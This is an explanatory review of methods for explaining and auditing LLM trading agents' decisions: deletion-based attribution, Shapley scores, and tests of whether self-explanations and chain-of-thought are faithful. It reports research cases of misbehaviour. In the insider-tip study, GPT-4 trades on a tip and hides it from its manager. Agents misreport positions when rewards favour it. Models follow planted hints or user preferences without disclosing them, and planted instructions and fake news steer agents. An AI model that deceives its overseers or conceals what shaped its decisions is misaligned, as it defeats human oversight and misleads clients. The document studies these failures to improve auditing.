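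The requests were also simple, such as a sum that needs a calculator. A trading agent may have several ways to get the same fact. If it can't call the price tool, it may find the price in a news article, and the price tool will then score low even though the decision depended on the price. Horovicz acknowledges that the method doesn't measure how tools work together or the order in which the agent calls them.

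Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure how likely the model is to repeat its original answer. They delete a random half or so of the sentences in the context and calculate the probability that the model would still produce the same words. After repeating this with different deletions, they fit

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $f(v)$ is that probability, $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure pushes small weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. This is why it needs so few trials: one example used 32 deletions to score 98 sentences. On summaries and question answering with two small models, the method matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and other alternatives.

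The method looks for sentences that led the model to its answer, whether or not those sentences support the answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in a text and the model followed them, the method ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. A fund with access to the model's token probabilities could use the method to look for a suspicious passage behind a strange order.

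The formula assumes that each sentence adds a fixed amount, whatever else is present. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that this assumption fails when several sources contain the same information, as the approval table illustrates. Fitting the formula to the table's eight rates, without the push towards zero, gives weights of 1.99 for the upgrade, 1.99 for the earnings and 0.38 for momentum. The fitted formula predicts that deleting the upgrade would lower the approval rate by 0.21, from 0.955 to 0.745, but the rate actually falls by 0.05. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a few deletions out of the fit and checking how well the formula predicts them, which would expose this error.

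### What the scores cost

Exact Shapley values require a result for every combination of inputs, which for 21 inputs means about 2.1 million. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, used an approximation to study how language models judge loan applications and other financial records. It picks a few random orders and adds the features one at a time in each. An order of $M$ features takes $M+1$ prompts, counting the one where every feature is missing. Missing features take their values from $B$ typical records, so each prompt has $B$ versions. With $T$ orders,

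$$\text{calls per decision}\approx T(M+1)B=4\times 22\times 5=440.$$

An older approximation would have taken about 2,205 calls. The researchers explained 250 decisions per dataset, which comes to 110,000 calls for one model on the loan data.

Their models gave a probability, so one call produced a usable number. An agent that only approves or refuses gives much less information per run. Running each prompt 20 times would raise the total from 440 runs to 8,800, and each run may include many model and tool calls. Combining the 21 features into five groups would cut the original 440 to 120, but the answer would be coarser. Someone who only wants to know whether the order depended on the upgrade can skip the scores and use all the runs to compare two versions of the prompt.

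### Removing or faking an analyst's rating

Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, tested an input much like the broker's upgrade. They collected 8,868 analyst reports on individual companies, each about 4,000 tokens long. The first sentence of each report gave the analyst's rating as bullish, neutral or bearish. Models read each report and gave their own rating. In one version the first sentence was intact, in another it was missing, and in a third it contained a fake rating that differed from the analyst's.

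| Model | Agreed with analyst, no rating shown | Agreed with analyst, rating shown | Agreed with fake rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |

The deletion test alone suggests that the rating had only a modest influence on GPT-4, which agreed with the analyst 6.4 percentage points more often when the sentence giving the rating was present. Agreement had little room to rise further because the other 4,000 tokens already contained the analyst's arguments.

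The fake ratings suggest a much stronger influence. With no rating shown, GPT-4 disagreed with the analyst on 10.5% of reports, so its answer could have matched the fake rating on at most 10.5%. With the fake rating shown, it matched on 48.8%. The fake rating therefore raised matches by at least 38 percentage points, even though the rest of the report supported a different rating.

Gemma showed the opposite pattern. The real rating raised its agreement by 10 points, but it matched the fake rating on 11.5% of reports, no more than it could have without seeing the fake rating. For either model, the effect of deleting a true rating would have been a poor guide to how the model responds to a false one.

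Hu and Zhao write that models followed fake ratings about 30% of the time on average, but the figures they give for 19 models average 38%. They found no strong link between a model's size and how often it followed the fake ratings. The experiment doesn't show that following analysts is profitable. The models' and analysts' ratings each matched later stock returns about a third of the time, and answering "neutral" every time would have been right 40% of the time.

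### Changing one part of a trading agent at a time

Hu and Zhao's models placed no orders. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, tested agents that traded, replaying one October of prices for about 100 US stocks. Each agent started with $5,000 and paid no trading costs. One type of agent chose its own tools and actions, and the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and execution. In each test the researchers interfered with one component and left the rest alone. These are the results for the agent that chose its own tools:

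| Change | Return for the month |
|---|---|
| None | 7.81% |
| Genuine news added | 11.59% |
| News added, some of it faked | 5.26% |
| Directional cues in the prompt reversed | 0.89% |
| False trades added to its saved records | 1.88% |
| Holdings of one stock misreported as zero | 9.83% |

The last row shows why returns are a poor measure of influence. The agent received false information that it did not own the stock, so it kept buying more, and its return went up because the stock was rising. The fixed-sequence agent received a false report that it held a stock, so it kept selling stock it didn't own and lost 61%. Both agents made bad decisions because of false information about their positions, but judged by returns alone, the first agent would seem to have benefited from the error.

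Yan and colleagues report a single figure per condition, and language-model agents vary between identical runs, so they go too far in attributing each change in return entirely to their interference. They also report no run that gave the fixed-sequence agent genuine news, so we can't tell how much the fake news affected it. The agent returned 5.83% with fake news, which they describe as close to the clean baseline, but its own clean return in the other tests was below 1%.

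To explain a particular order, an investigator would do better to find the first decision that differs between the normal and altered runs. After that, the two agents hold different shares and cash, so later differences reflect both the altered input and the earlier trades.

Tests with altered or invented headlines also show that news feeds can mislead agents. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), fabricated news succeeded 62% of the time on average across 10,000 decisions on 15 stocks. In one set of tests that Ren and colleagues describe, 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade.

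### Influence from outside the log

All these experiments change the agent's inputs, but they cannot remove what the model memorised in training. If an agent buys a stock in a backtest because the model memorised that the shares rose sharply that week, every input might get a low score, and the scores would not show the reason for the trade.

An early test of whether a model was using its memory of what happened next was to hide the company's name. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), Glasserman and Lin had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad news, first with the real company names and then with the names replaced. They compared trading strategies based on the two sets of judgements over a period covered by the model's training. Hiding the names raised returns, most of all for large companies. This surprised them,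 because hiding the names should have lowered returns if the model had been relying on its memory of later events. They concluded that the model's general knowledge of a company distracted it from the headline, and that this lowered returns more than any memory of outcomes raised them.

That result comes from an old model and a narrow task. In *HindsightBench* (2026), Jia tested newer models by showing, hiding or shifting the date on monthly summaries of the economy. The economic figures stayed the same, so any change in the answer had to come from the date. Ren and colleagues report that all six models from the 2026 generation showed hindsight triggered by the date. The models' knowledge also ended three to six months before the cutoff their developers stated. A more recent benchmark, *FinCutBench* (2026), measures a model's financial knowledge month by month and estimates when its accuracy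 begins to decline.

Hiding names and dates doesn't fully solve the problem. In other research that Ren and colleagues review, models worked out masked company names and dates from small clues. Hiding dates can also remove information a model legitimately needs, since the same inflation figure may call for different trades in different years. A stronger test compares a model's performance on periods before and after its training data ends. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) found that the excess returns of standard models fell by more than 15 percentage points in the later period, while those of models built to lack later knowledge stayed stable. The stable results make a harder market a less likely explanation for the drop.

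For a live order, the model can't have memorised the outcome, though what it learned about the company in training can still affect the decision. But if a fund investigates a March order in December by replaying it on a newer model, that model's training data may include what the stock did in April. The replay can then produce a different decision from an identical context.

### Credit in a team of agents

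In a team, the units can be whole agents. The Market Regime Council, the cryptocurrency system that Pei and colleagues built, has a price specialist, a blockchain specialist and an economic specialist. Each produces a portfolio alone, each pair debates and produces a joint one, and all three together produce another. That makes seven coalitions, few enough for exact Shapley values. For each coalition $S$, the system calculates

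$$v(S)=\gamma_\rho\,\text{Sharpe}(S)+\gamma_\mu\,\text{mean return}(S),\qquad \gamma_\rho+\gamma_\mu=1,$$

from the past returns of that coalition's portfolios. The Sharpe ratio is the average excess return divided by its volatility. Any specialist with a negative Shapley value gets zero credit. The system blends the credits with equal weights while it has little history, then adjusts them for market conditions.

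Replacing this credit scheme with equal weights lowered risk-adjusted returns in all five repetitions of a backtest, so the credits are useful for running the portfolio, but credit for past returns doesn't explain why the system placed a particular order. After the first 100 days, the price specialist's weight averaged 0.50 and the economic specialist's 0.15, which leaves 0.35 for the blockchain specialist. Suppose that one day the economic specialist wants 20% of the portfolio in Ether, the price specialist wants 2%, and the blockchain specialist wants none. Ignoring the joint portfolios and later risk adjustments, their contributions to the Ether position are

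$$0.15\times20=3,\qquad 0.50\times2=1,\qquad 0.35\times0=0$$

percentage points. The specialist with the least credit is responsible for three quarters of the position.

The system records the individual portfolios, the weights and the later adjustments, so a reviewer could do this arithmetic for a real order. The reviewer could then identify which specialist's portfolio included the Ether, but not which news item led that specialist to include it.

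### Edits that create a different prompt

Removing text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. A news summary might contain "Northfield raised its forecast. Eastway issued a profit warning. Its shares fell 9%." Without the second sentence, the 9% fall appears to be Northfield's. An agent that then refuses to buy Northfield is responding to a false claim that the edit introduced.

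Deleting single words is even riskier, since removing "not" from an instruction can reverse it. The agent's response to the edited prompt is then weak evidence of how it handled the original. Editing whole facts avoids many of these accidents. The investigator can also read a sample of the edited prompts and try a second replacement, such as a neutral sentence of similar length. If the score differs greatly between the two replacements, part of it may be due to the wording of the edit.

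Inputs that overlap or work together need joint tests, like the earlier deletion of both the upgrade and the earnings. Twenty-one inputs form 210 pairs, so the investigator will usually have to pick the combinations that make economic sense.

### When the decision takes many steps

An influence score for the final verdict can miss an input that mattered earlier. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that reads about someone born in 1990 and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Scoring the second sentence may identify no source, because the first sentence stays in place during the test and already contains the year. The approval agent's note about the upgrade creates the same problem. The investigator can avoid it by measuring the total effect or by scoring the note as well as the verdict.

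Chaduvula and colleagues tried to apply influence scores to complete runs. An agent attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks, and another model read the records and flagged problems such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of a booking's current state. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict success from those flags and calculated a Shapley-based score for each flag. Failure to stick to the customer's intent scored highest, at 0.473, followed by losing track of the state, at 0.422.

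Those scores explain the statistical model's predictions, which may differ from what caused the agent to fail. Their ranking doesn't match a comparison of success rates. Runs flagged for losing track succeeded 37.5% of the time and other runs 73.5%, a gap of 36 points, while the gap for the customer's intent was 20 points. Both measures are averages over many runs. A fund with similar results could reasonably check whether its agents track their holdings correctly, but to explain one losing trade, someone would have to find the step in that run where the agent's idea of its position stopped matching the account.

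## Testing the agent's own explanation against its behaviour

The quickest way to find out why the approval agent approved an order is to ask it, which takes one more call to the model. To test the answer with reruns, an investigator uses it to predict what the agent will do with a changed input, runs the agent on that input in a fresh context, and compares the result with the prediction.

Working out the prediction takes the most care. Suppose the agent has the approval rates in the earlier table and has approved the order with all three inputs showing. These are some explanations it might give:

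| Explanation | What it predicts | Approval rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong earnings were enough for me to approve" | Approval with only the earnings showing | 0.80 | Correct |
| "I would have refused without the earnings" | Refusal with the earnings deleted | 0.85 | Wrong |
| "I would have refused with neither earnings nor an upgrade" | Refusal with both deleted | 0.20 | Correct |
| "The upgrade played no part" | The same rate with or without the upgrade, whatever else is showing | 0.10 without and 0.80 with, when nothing else is showing | Wrong |

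A rationale such as "approved because of strong earnings" could mean either of the first two, only one of which is correct. The investigator should ask the agent which it means before running any tests. Otherwise the investigator may be tempted to settle on whichever reading the results support.

The rerun needs a fresh context because a model that can see its earlier verdict and explanation may stay consistent with them. It also needs to be repeated. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanation, criticises tests that treat a single run as definitive, since both the answer and the explanation can change even when the input stays the same. If the agent cites the earnings in the first run and the upgrade in the second, the investigator has two explanations to test.

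### Asking which change would reverse the decision

A self-generated counterfactual is a model's own statement of which change to the input would have reversed its decision. Mayne and colleagues tested such statements in 2025 on seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models used two to four facts to predict whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each dataset contained every possible combination of the facts, at most 1,936. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every combination, so for any prediction they could find the most similar case with the opposite prediction.

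When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but the change was usually much larger than necessary. When o3 was asked to alter a house so that the prediction would rise above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Similarly, a trading agent could truthfully tell a client that it would have refused the order if the company had gone bankrupt, but this would explain almost nothing about the order.

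When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the models changed the inputs too little. On the income data, the average share of counterfactuals that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. No model named the exact smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any dataset, and the average was about 15%. These errors are more dangerous for a client, because an agent that wrongly claims it would have refused the order if earnings had been 1% lower makes its approval seem more marginal than it was.

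Mayne and colleagues checked some possible reasons for the failures. When they reworded the income question 50 ways, 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, so unstable predictions don't explain the failures, at least for that model. Difficulty calculating distances doesn't explain them either, because o3 picked the nearest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials and still failed the main task. In a sample of 30 reasoning texts, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

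*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for large models. The study tested ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a film review as positive or negative, or judged how two sentences were logically related. It then edited the text as little as possible to get a different answer, and classified the edited version. The share of edits that changed the model's answer had a correlation of 0.87 with model size, and rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance.

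The tasks account for some of this disagreement. A model can reverse its verdict on a film review by changing "superb" to "dreadful", without predicting exactly where its verdict would change. To find the smallest change in the income task, it has to predict whether its own answer switches at age 31 or 36. The range of models also matters, because Kalyvas and colleagues compared small and large models within two families, while the other study tested only leading commercial models and open models with at least 27 billion parameters.

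The two studies also measured minimality differently. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edited text stayed to the original, because nobody can search every possible film review for the nearest one that reverses a verdict. This doesn't establish that an edit was minimal, since it can preserve 95% of a review and still be much larger than necessary. Mayne and colleagues could compare each answer with the true minimum.

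The gain from size can't continue indefinitely. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, and at 12 points each they would add more than 70 points to a rate that cannot exceed 100%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of levelling off in a different test of self-explanations. Results improved steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models, but showed no clear trend among commercial models. Size probably matters a great deal when choosing between a very small model and a medium one, but is little help in choosing among leading models.

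Kalyvas and colleagues also found that the way someone asks for a counterfactual can make it look better while making it less accurate. When the model first had to identify the main reason for its answer and then edit that part of the text, its edits were smaller and fell more often on passages that human annotators had marked as important. However, they reversed the answer less often. If a fund asks its agent for "the key reason" before asking what would have changed the decision, the answers could impress reviewers more but predict the agent's behaviour less well.

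### Describing what each input does

An agent can also explain itself by stating which way each input pushes its decisions. AlMarri and colleagues tested such statements on financial data. Four models predicted whether companies would go bankrupt, whether borrowers would repay, and whether finance workers' licences would lapse. The researchers then gave each model one feature name at a time and asked whether that feature's impact would be positive, neutral or negative. They compared each answer with the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP scores, the Shapley-based scores described earlier.

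When the models also had to give a short rationale, their answers matched the scores for between 29% and 57% of features, averaged over the three datasets. Random guessing among three options would match 33%. There were only 47 features, so small differences from chance mean little. Gemma 2 9B matched 27, well above the roughly 16 expected from guessing. Llama 3.2 3B matched 21, which may be slightly better than chance. Mistral 7B matched 16 and Qwen 2.5 7B matched 14. Asking for the rationale raised every model's average match by only 2 to 8 points.

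The errors extended to the features that most influenced the predictions. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models were responding to the features' names. A name containing "profit" or "liabilities" suggests how a feature should affect the prediction, whether or not the model uses the number that way. The researchers propose replacing the names with neutral labels, which would also be a useful check on a trading agent that claims to rely on "quality" or "value".

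These results don't show how well a current agent can explain one order. The models were small and already old when the study appeared. The prompt's question about a feature's effect "on the classification task" could reasonably be read as being about real companies and borrowers rather than the model's own predictions. A model that correctly answered that higher profits make bankruptcy less likely would count as wrong if its own predictions went the other way. The question was also about a feature's effect in general, while a client asks about its effect on one order. To test an explanation of one order, the investigator would ask the agent whether the earnings raised or lowered the chance of approving it, then rerun the decision without the earnings to check the answer.

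### Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

In another group of tests, researchers plant a cause by adding a hint to a question. They see whether the model's answer changes to match the hint, then check whether its step-by-step reasoning, known as its chain of thought, mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), their work and later tests showed that models often follow a hint without mentioning it.

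*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, states precisely how it counts acknowledgements. The researchers keep only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, then add a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The score is

$$\frac{\text{answers that switched to the hint, with reasoning that acknowledges its influence}}{\text{answers that switched to the hint}}.$$

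Suppose a fund takes 100 orders that its agent refused and adds the line "the desk head likes this one" to each. The agent now approves 40, and in 10 of those it acknowledges in its reasoning that the line affected the decision. The acknowledgement rate is 25%. The 60 orders it still refused don't count, because the line didn't change those decisions. But if the agent would have approved 10 of the 100 on a rerun without the line, about 10 of the 40 approvals may have had nothing to do with the line, and the agent would have been right not to mention it in those cases.

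In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied hint tests to models trained to reason at length. When they followed a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a reviewer shouldn't take a long, detailed rationale as a sign of candour.

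Hints may become less useful as they stop influencing models' answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this a vanishing signal and quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no workable tests dedicated to faithful reasoning. But other planted information still affects many recent models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, by giving them information about the user's preferences. In one case, a model saw material that revealed the user's politics, then answered a question about a county's vote on resettling refugees. The answers followed the user's preference between 43% and 58% of the time, depending on how the information arrived.

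The experiment is especially relevant to trading agents because it placed the same text either in the user's message or in the response to a tool call. The text either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from material such as emails and browsing history. The researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to that preference, rather than just a passing mention of it.

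On every model, the reasoning recorded that decision less often when the information came from a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap for tools ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1 32B. A trading agent gets most of its information through tools, so tests that put a hint in the user's message may overstate how much its reasoning discloses. However, the study used personal preferences and tool calls written by the researchers, so the size of the gap could be quite different for an agent that looks up prices and news.

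To see how much influence goes unrecorded, Gema and colleagues multiply two rates:

$$\text{unrecorded influence}=\text{share of answers that follow the preference}\times(1-\text{share of those that record it}).$$

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this in 60% of them, the share of all answers that follow it without a record is $0.5\times0.4=0.20$. A model that rarely follows the preference therefore has a low rate, even if its reasoning seldom records the influence. The rate was higher for tool responses on all 15 models, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

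Telling the models to cite the source of each piece of information and state how it shaped the answer did not reliably improve disclosure. The instruction narrowed the gap in unrecorded influence between tool responses and user messages for seven models but widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded influence from user messages rose. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. A fund that adds "cite everything that influenced you" to its agent's instructions should therefore measure whether disclosure has improved.

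Gema and colleagues tested whether unrecorded influence can be spotted by reading the full transcript. They had GPT-5.6-Luna score each transcript for signs that the answer had been tailored to the user. A transcript where the answer followed the preference scored higher than one where it didn't 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the reasoning improved this by only 1 or 2 points when the preference came from the user, and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool.

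All these figures depend on the judge used to assess the reasoning. Gema and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for their main results, and disclosure rates were higher for every model with a second judge. The figures also depend on which text the judge reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models had followed a misleading hint, and treated the hidden reasoning and the visible answer as separate texts. If the judge reads only a summary of the reasoning, an acknowledgement may be missing because the summary left it out.

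Reasoning can also fail to show why a model reached one verdict rather than another. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. With explicit attributions removed, the two reasoning texts were 96% as similar as texts that led to the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning was significantly less similar when its answer changed. Overall similarity can obscure an important difference, since two memos about the same stock will share most of their words even if one sentence determines the verdict. But a reviewer who sees only the approving memo could easily overlook how little would have to change for it to support a refusal.

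*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, which is more likely on difficult tasks. An agent that works out a position size over several steps of arithmetic probably depends on those steps. But it may not need any written reasoning to approve a small, routine order, so the rationale it gives there is more likely to have had no effect on the decision.

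### Reports from agents that act

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio and gave it an insider tip about a merger. The model knew that management would not approve of using the tip, but it traded on it anyway, then hid this from its manager by giving another reason for the trade. The log contained the tip, so anyone with access to the log could see that the report had omitted it. An investigator would also have to rerun the agent without the tip to establish that it caused the trade.

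An agent that leaves something out of its report may be concealing it, or may just write short reports. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) rebuilds the scenario to separate these possibilities. It supplies a history in which the agent either made the trade or did not, regardless of what the model would have chosen. It also varies whether the manager already knows where the trade came from, while keeping the rewards the same. If an agent mentions the tip to a manager who knows about it but omits it for one who doesn't, brevity is a poor explanation, because the uninformed manager is the one who needs to be told.

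Rewards can also give an agent a reason to misreport. In *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026), two simulated traders, both running on Llama 3.3 70B, report their positions to a manager who cannot see their trades. In one version, their budgets depend on their actual trades, so a false report gains them nothing. In the other, the manager divides a fixed pot of money between them according to what they report. False reports in the first version suggest mistakes or careless habits, and any increase in the second suggests that the reward affects what they report. According to the paper's subtitle, speech is "a weak proxy for action" in such hierarchies. A fund whose manager agent relies on a trader agent's report should check the stated position against the broker's records.

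*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations from six models playing poker. Poker resembles trading in that players risk money on incomplete information and have to guess what others will do. Before each action, the model wrote a short explanation and committed to a move. A separate language model then compared the explanation with the move, the odds and the state of the game. Explanations were flagged as rationalised if, for example, they contradicted the evidence or left out something important to the decision.

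The share of flagged explanations roughly doubled once the game became more complicated:

| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Flagged as rationalised |
|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% |
| After three shared cards | 411 | 61% |
| After the fourth | 291 | 64% |
| After the fifth | 192 | 65% |

The rate was also 77% for high-risk actions, compared with 38% for the rest. If trading agents behave similarly, their explanations will be least reliable for the large, complicated trades that people most want explained.

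But the judge had no direct evidence of what had caused each move, so it could flag an explanation for bad poker reasoning that really had led to the move, or pass a sensible explanation invented to fit. Its scores also agreed less with a separate rule-based check once shared cards appeared, so some of the increase may come from worse judging. However, the rule-based check flagged all 278 high-risk actions, which suggests it was penalising risk more than bad explanations.

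Another part of the study did use reruns. The models kept numerical ratings of their opponents, such as their aggressiveness, and read them before acting. Wang and colleagues changed one rating at a time, kept the rest of the situation the same, and ran each model 50 times in each direction. The changes were large enough to move a rating from 0.50 to 0.92. Changing the aggressiveness rating altered 26% of decisions, and 89% of the shifts went in the direction the researchers expected. This is better evidence that the models used their stated beliefs than any judgement of how well an explanation reads. An investigator could run the same test on a trading agent that records a confidence level or a market outlook and reads it later.

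### When a self-explanation is worth having

Despite these failures, self-explanations can contain useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured it by asking whether an explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people or situations and asked for a yes-or-no decision with an explanation. Five other models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case, which differed in no more than two facts. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

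$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed a third of the errors, and the NSG is 0.33.

Explanations from all 18 models helped with the predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%. The 7,000 pairs of cases came from real data on subjects such as heart disease, bank marketing and staff turnover, so the facts changed together in realistic ways. Gains by subject ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3 32B, someone who always knew its most likely answer would have scored 78%, compared with 36% for its explanations. The gains don't show whether a model's explanations draw on inside knowledge of its own workings,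 since a sensible account from anyone might help with the predictions.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve and kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. An agent could mislead a client in the same way by saying it declined an order because it never trades before earnings announcements, when it would have accepted the same order for a company it was biased towards.

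An explanation that predicts a large change in the agent's behaviour takes few runs to check. If the agent says "I would have refused with neither earnings nor an upgrade", the approval rate should drop sharply when both are removed, and in the example it falls from 0.90 to 0.20. By the earlier formula, detecting a drop that large takes seven runs per version, or ten with the correction for small samples, which is far fewer than scoring every input would take. The investigator can also use the agent's answer to choose which combination of inputs to test. Even if the agent is often wrong about itself, its answer may be a better starting point than a pair picked at random.

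Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built this kind of checking into a system that reviews money-laundering alerts. A language model reads the evidence on each alert, recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate it, and cites the items that support its recommendation. It then proposes small factual changes that should reverse the recommendation, such as removing a link to a risky counterparty. The system keeps a change only if a separate validator (a set of rules or a simple scoring model) responds to it as expected and the language model's new rationale fits the altered facts.

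They compared three versions on synthetic alerts:

| System | Found a valid reversing change | Responded properly when key evidence was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| With evidence retrieval | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| With retrieval and counterfactual checks | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The recommendations were also slightly better with the checks. The score that combines the share of suspicious alerts the system escalated with the share of its escalations that were correct rose from 0.59 to 0.62.

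The rise from 0.41 to 0.58 is less direct evidence of faithfulness than it appears. The validator decided whether a change counted as a reversal, so the figure measures how well the proposals matched the validator's decisions, which may differ from the language model's. The system had also used the validator to select those proposals. The last column is more informative because it comes from running the language model again without an important item of evidence. However, that test partly checked whether the model stopped citing the missing item, and the system already rejected citations to evidence it hadn't supplied. Torres and colleagues don't name the language models they used, which makes the results hard to compare with others.

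A fund that adopts the idea should rerun the approving agent on each proposed change and use its verdicts to judge whether the explanation passes. It should also record the proposals that fail. If the agent offers five counterfactuals and the client sees only the one that worked, the client will greatly overestimate how well the agent can explain its own decisions.

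## Whether a model knows its reasons or only reads its log

A client might ask in December why the approval agent approved an order in March. The session would be long over, so the fund would have to give the agent's model the decision log, which a different model could read just as well. The original model is the better one to ask only if it has privileged access, meaning knowledge of its own workings that an outsider with the same records would lack.

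### Same session, saved log or different model

If someone asks the agent to explain the trade right after the approval, in the same session, the model can draw on more than the words in its context. A language model computes thousands of numbers for each token it reads or writes, and uses them when it writes later tokens. The numbers it computed while reading the broker's upgrade are still available when it writes its explanation, and they may reflect how much the upgrade mattered.

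If the fund gives the same model the log months later, the model has to compute those numbers again. An exact copy of the session, fed to the same version of the model, would reproduce them apart from rounding, because they depend only on the text and the model's parameters. But the log may contain only a summary of the reasoning, and the vendor may have retired the model. The fund is also likely to paste the log into a new prompt that asks why "the agent" acted as it did, and the model will then process the same words differently.

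A different model reading the same log computes different numbers from it because its parameters are different. It has to infer the cause of the trade from the log and from what it has learned about how agents tend to behave.

The original model may do the same thing, treating the log as a story about some agent and considering what a sensible agent would have responded to. Having made the decision helps it only if it uses its own parameters in a way the outsider can't, such as working out internally what it would have answered without the upgrade. Mayne and colleagues found a model writing about its own decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. They point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate context.

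Staying in the session may help a little, since Kalyvas and colleagues got their best flip rates in 12 of 20 settings by keeping the original chat. But the chat also lets a model stay consistent with what it has already said.

### How to test for privileged access

An accurate self-explanation doesn't show that the agent has privileged access to its reasons. If the agent correctly says that it would have refused the order with neither earnings nor an upgrade, an experienced trader might have guessed the same. The test is to give the original model and an outsider the same records and questions, check their answers against reruns, and see whether the original model does better. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) set a demanding standard for the outsider, which should be a stronger model that has the original model's training data.

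A difference in general ability can distort the comparison. One remedy is to take two models and have each answer questions about both. If $A_{ij}$ is the accuracy of model $i$ on questions about model $j$, the average self-advantage is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(A_{11}-A_{21})+(A_{22}-A_{12})\bigr].$$

If model 1 is just better at such questions, $A_{11}$ and $A_{12}$ both rise and the effect cancels. The effect also cancels if model 1 is unusually easy to predict, because $A_{11}$ and $A_{21}$ both rise.

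Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's doesn't remove the effect of similarity, because a model always resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. If a model predicts what an agent would do by considering what it thinks of the trade, it will be right more often about itself because its opinions match its own behaviour. A fund that only wants correct answers would still benefit, but it could get nearly the same benefit from a close relative of the original model. Song and colleagues therefore want the other model in the comparison to be as similar to the original as possible.

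### Predicting its own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models about their answers to prompts they had not yet answered. A typical question gave the start of a sentence and asked for the second character of what the model would write next. Others asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Each model trained on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and an outsider trained on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. The researchers then tested both on kinds of prompt that neither had trained on:

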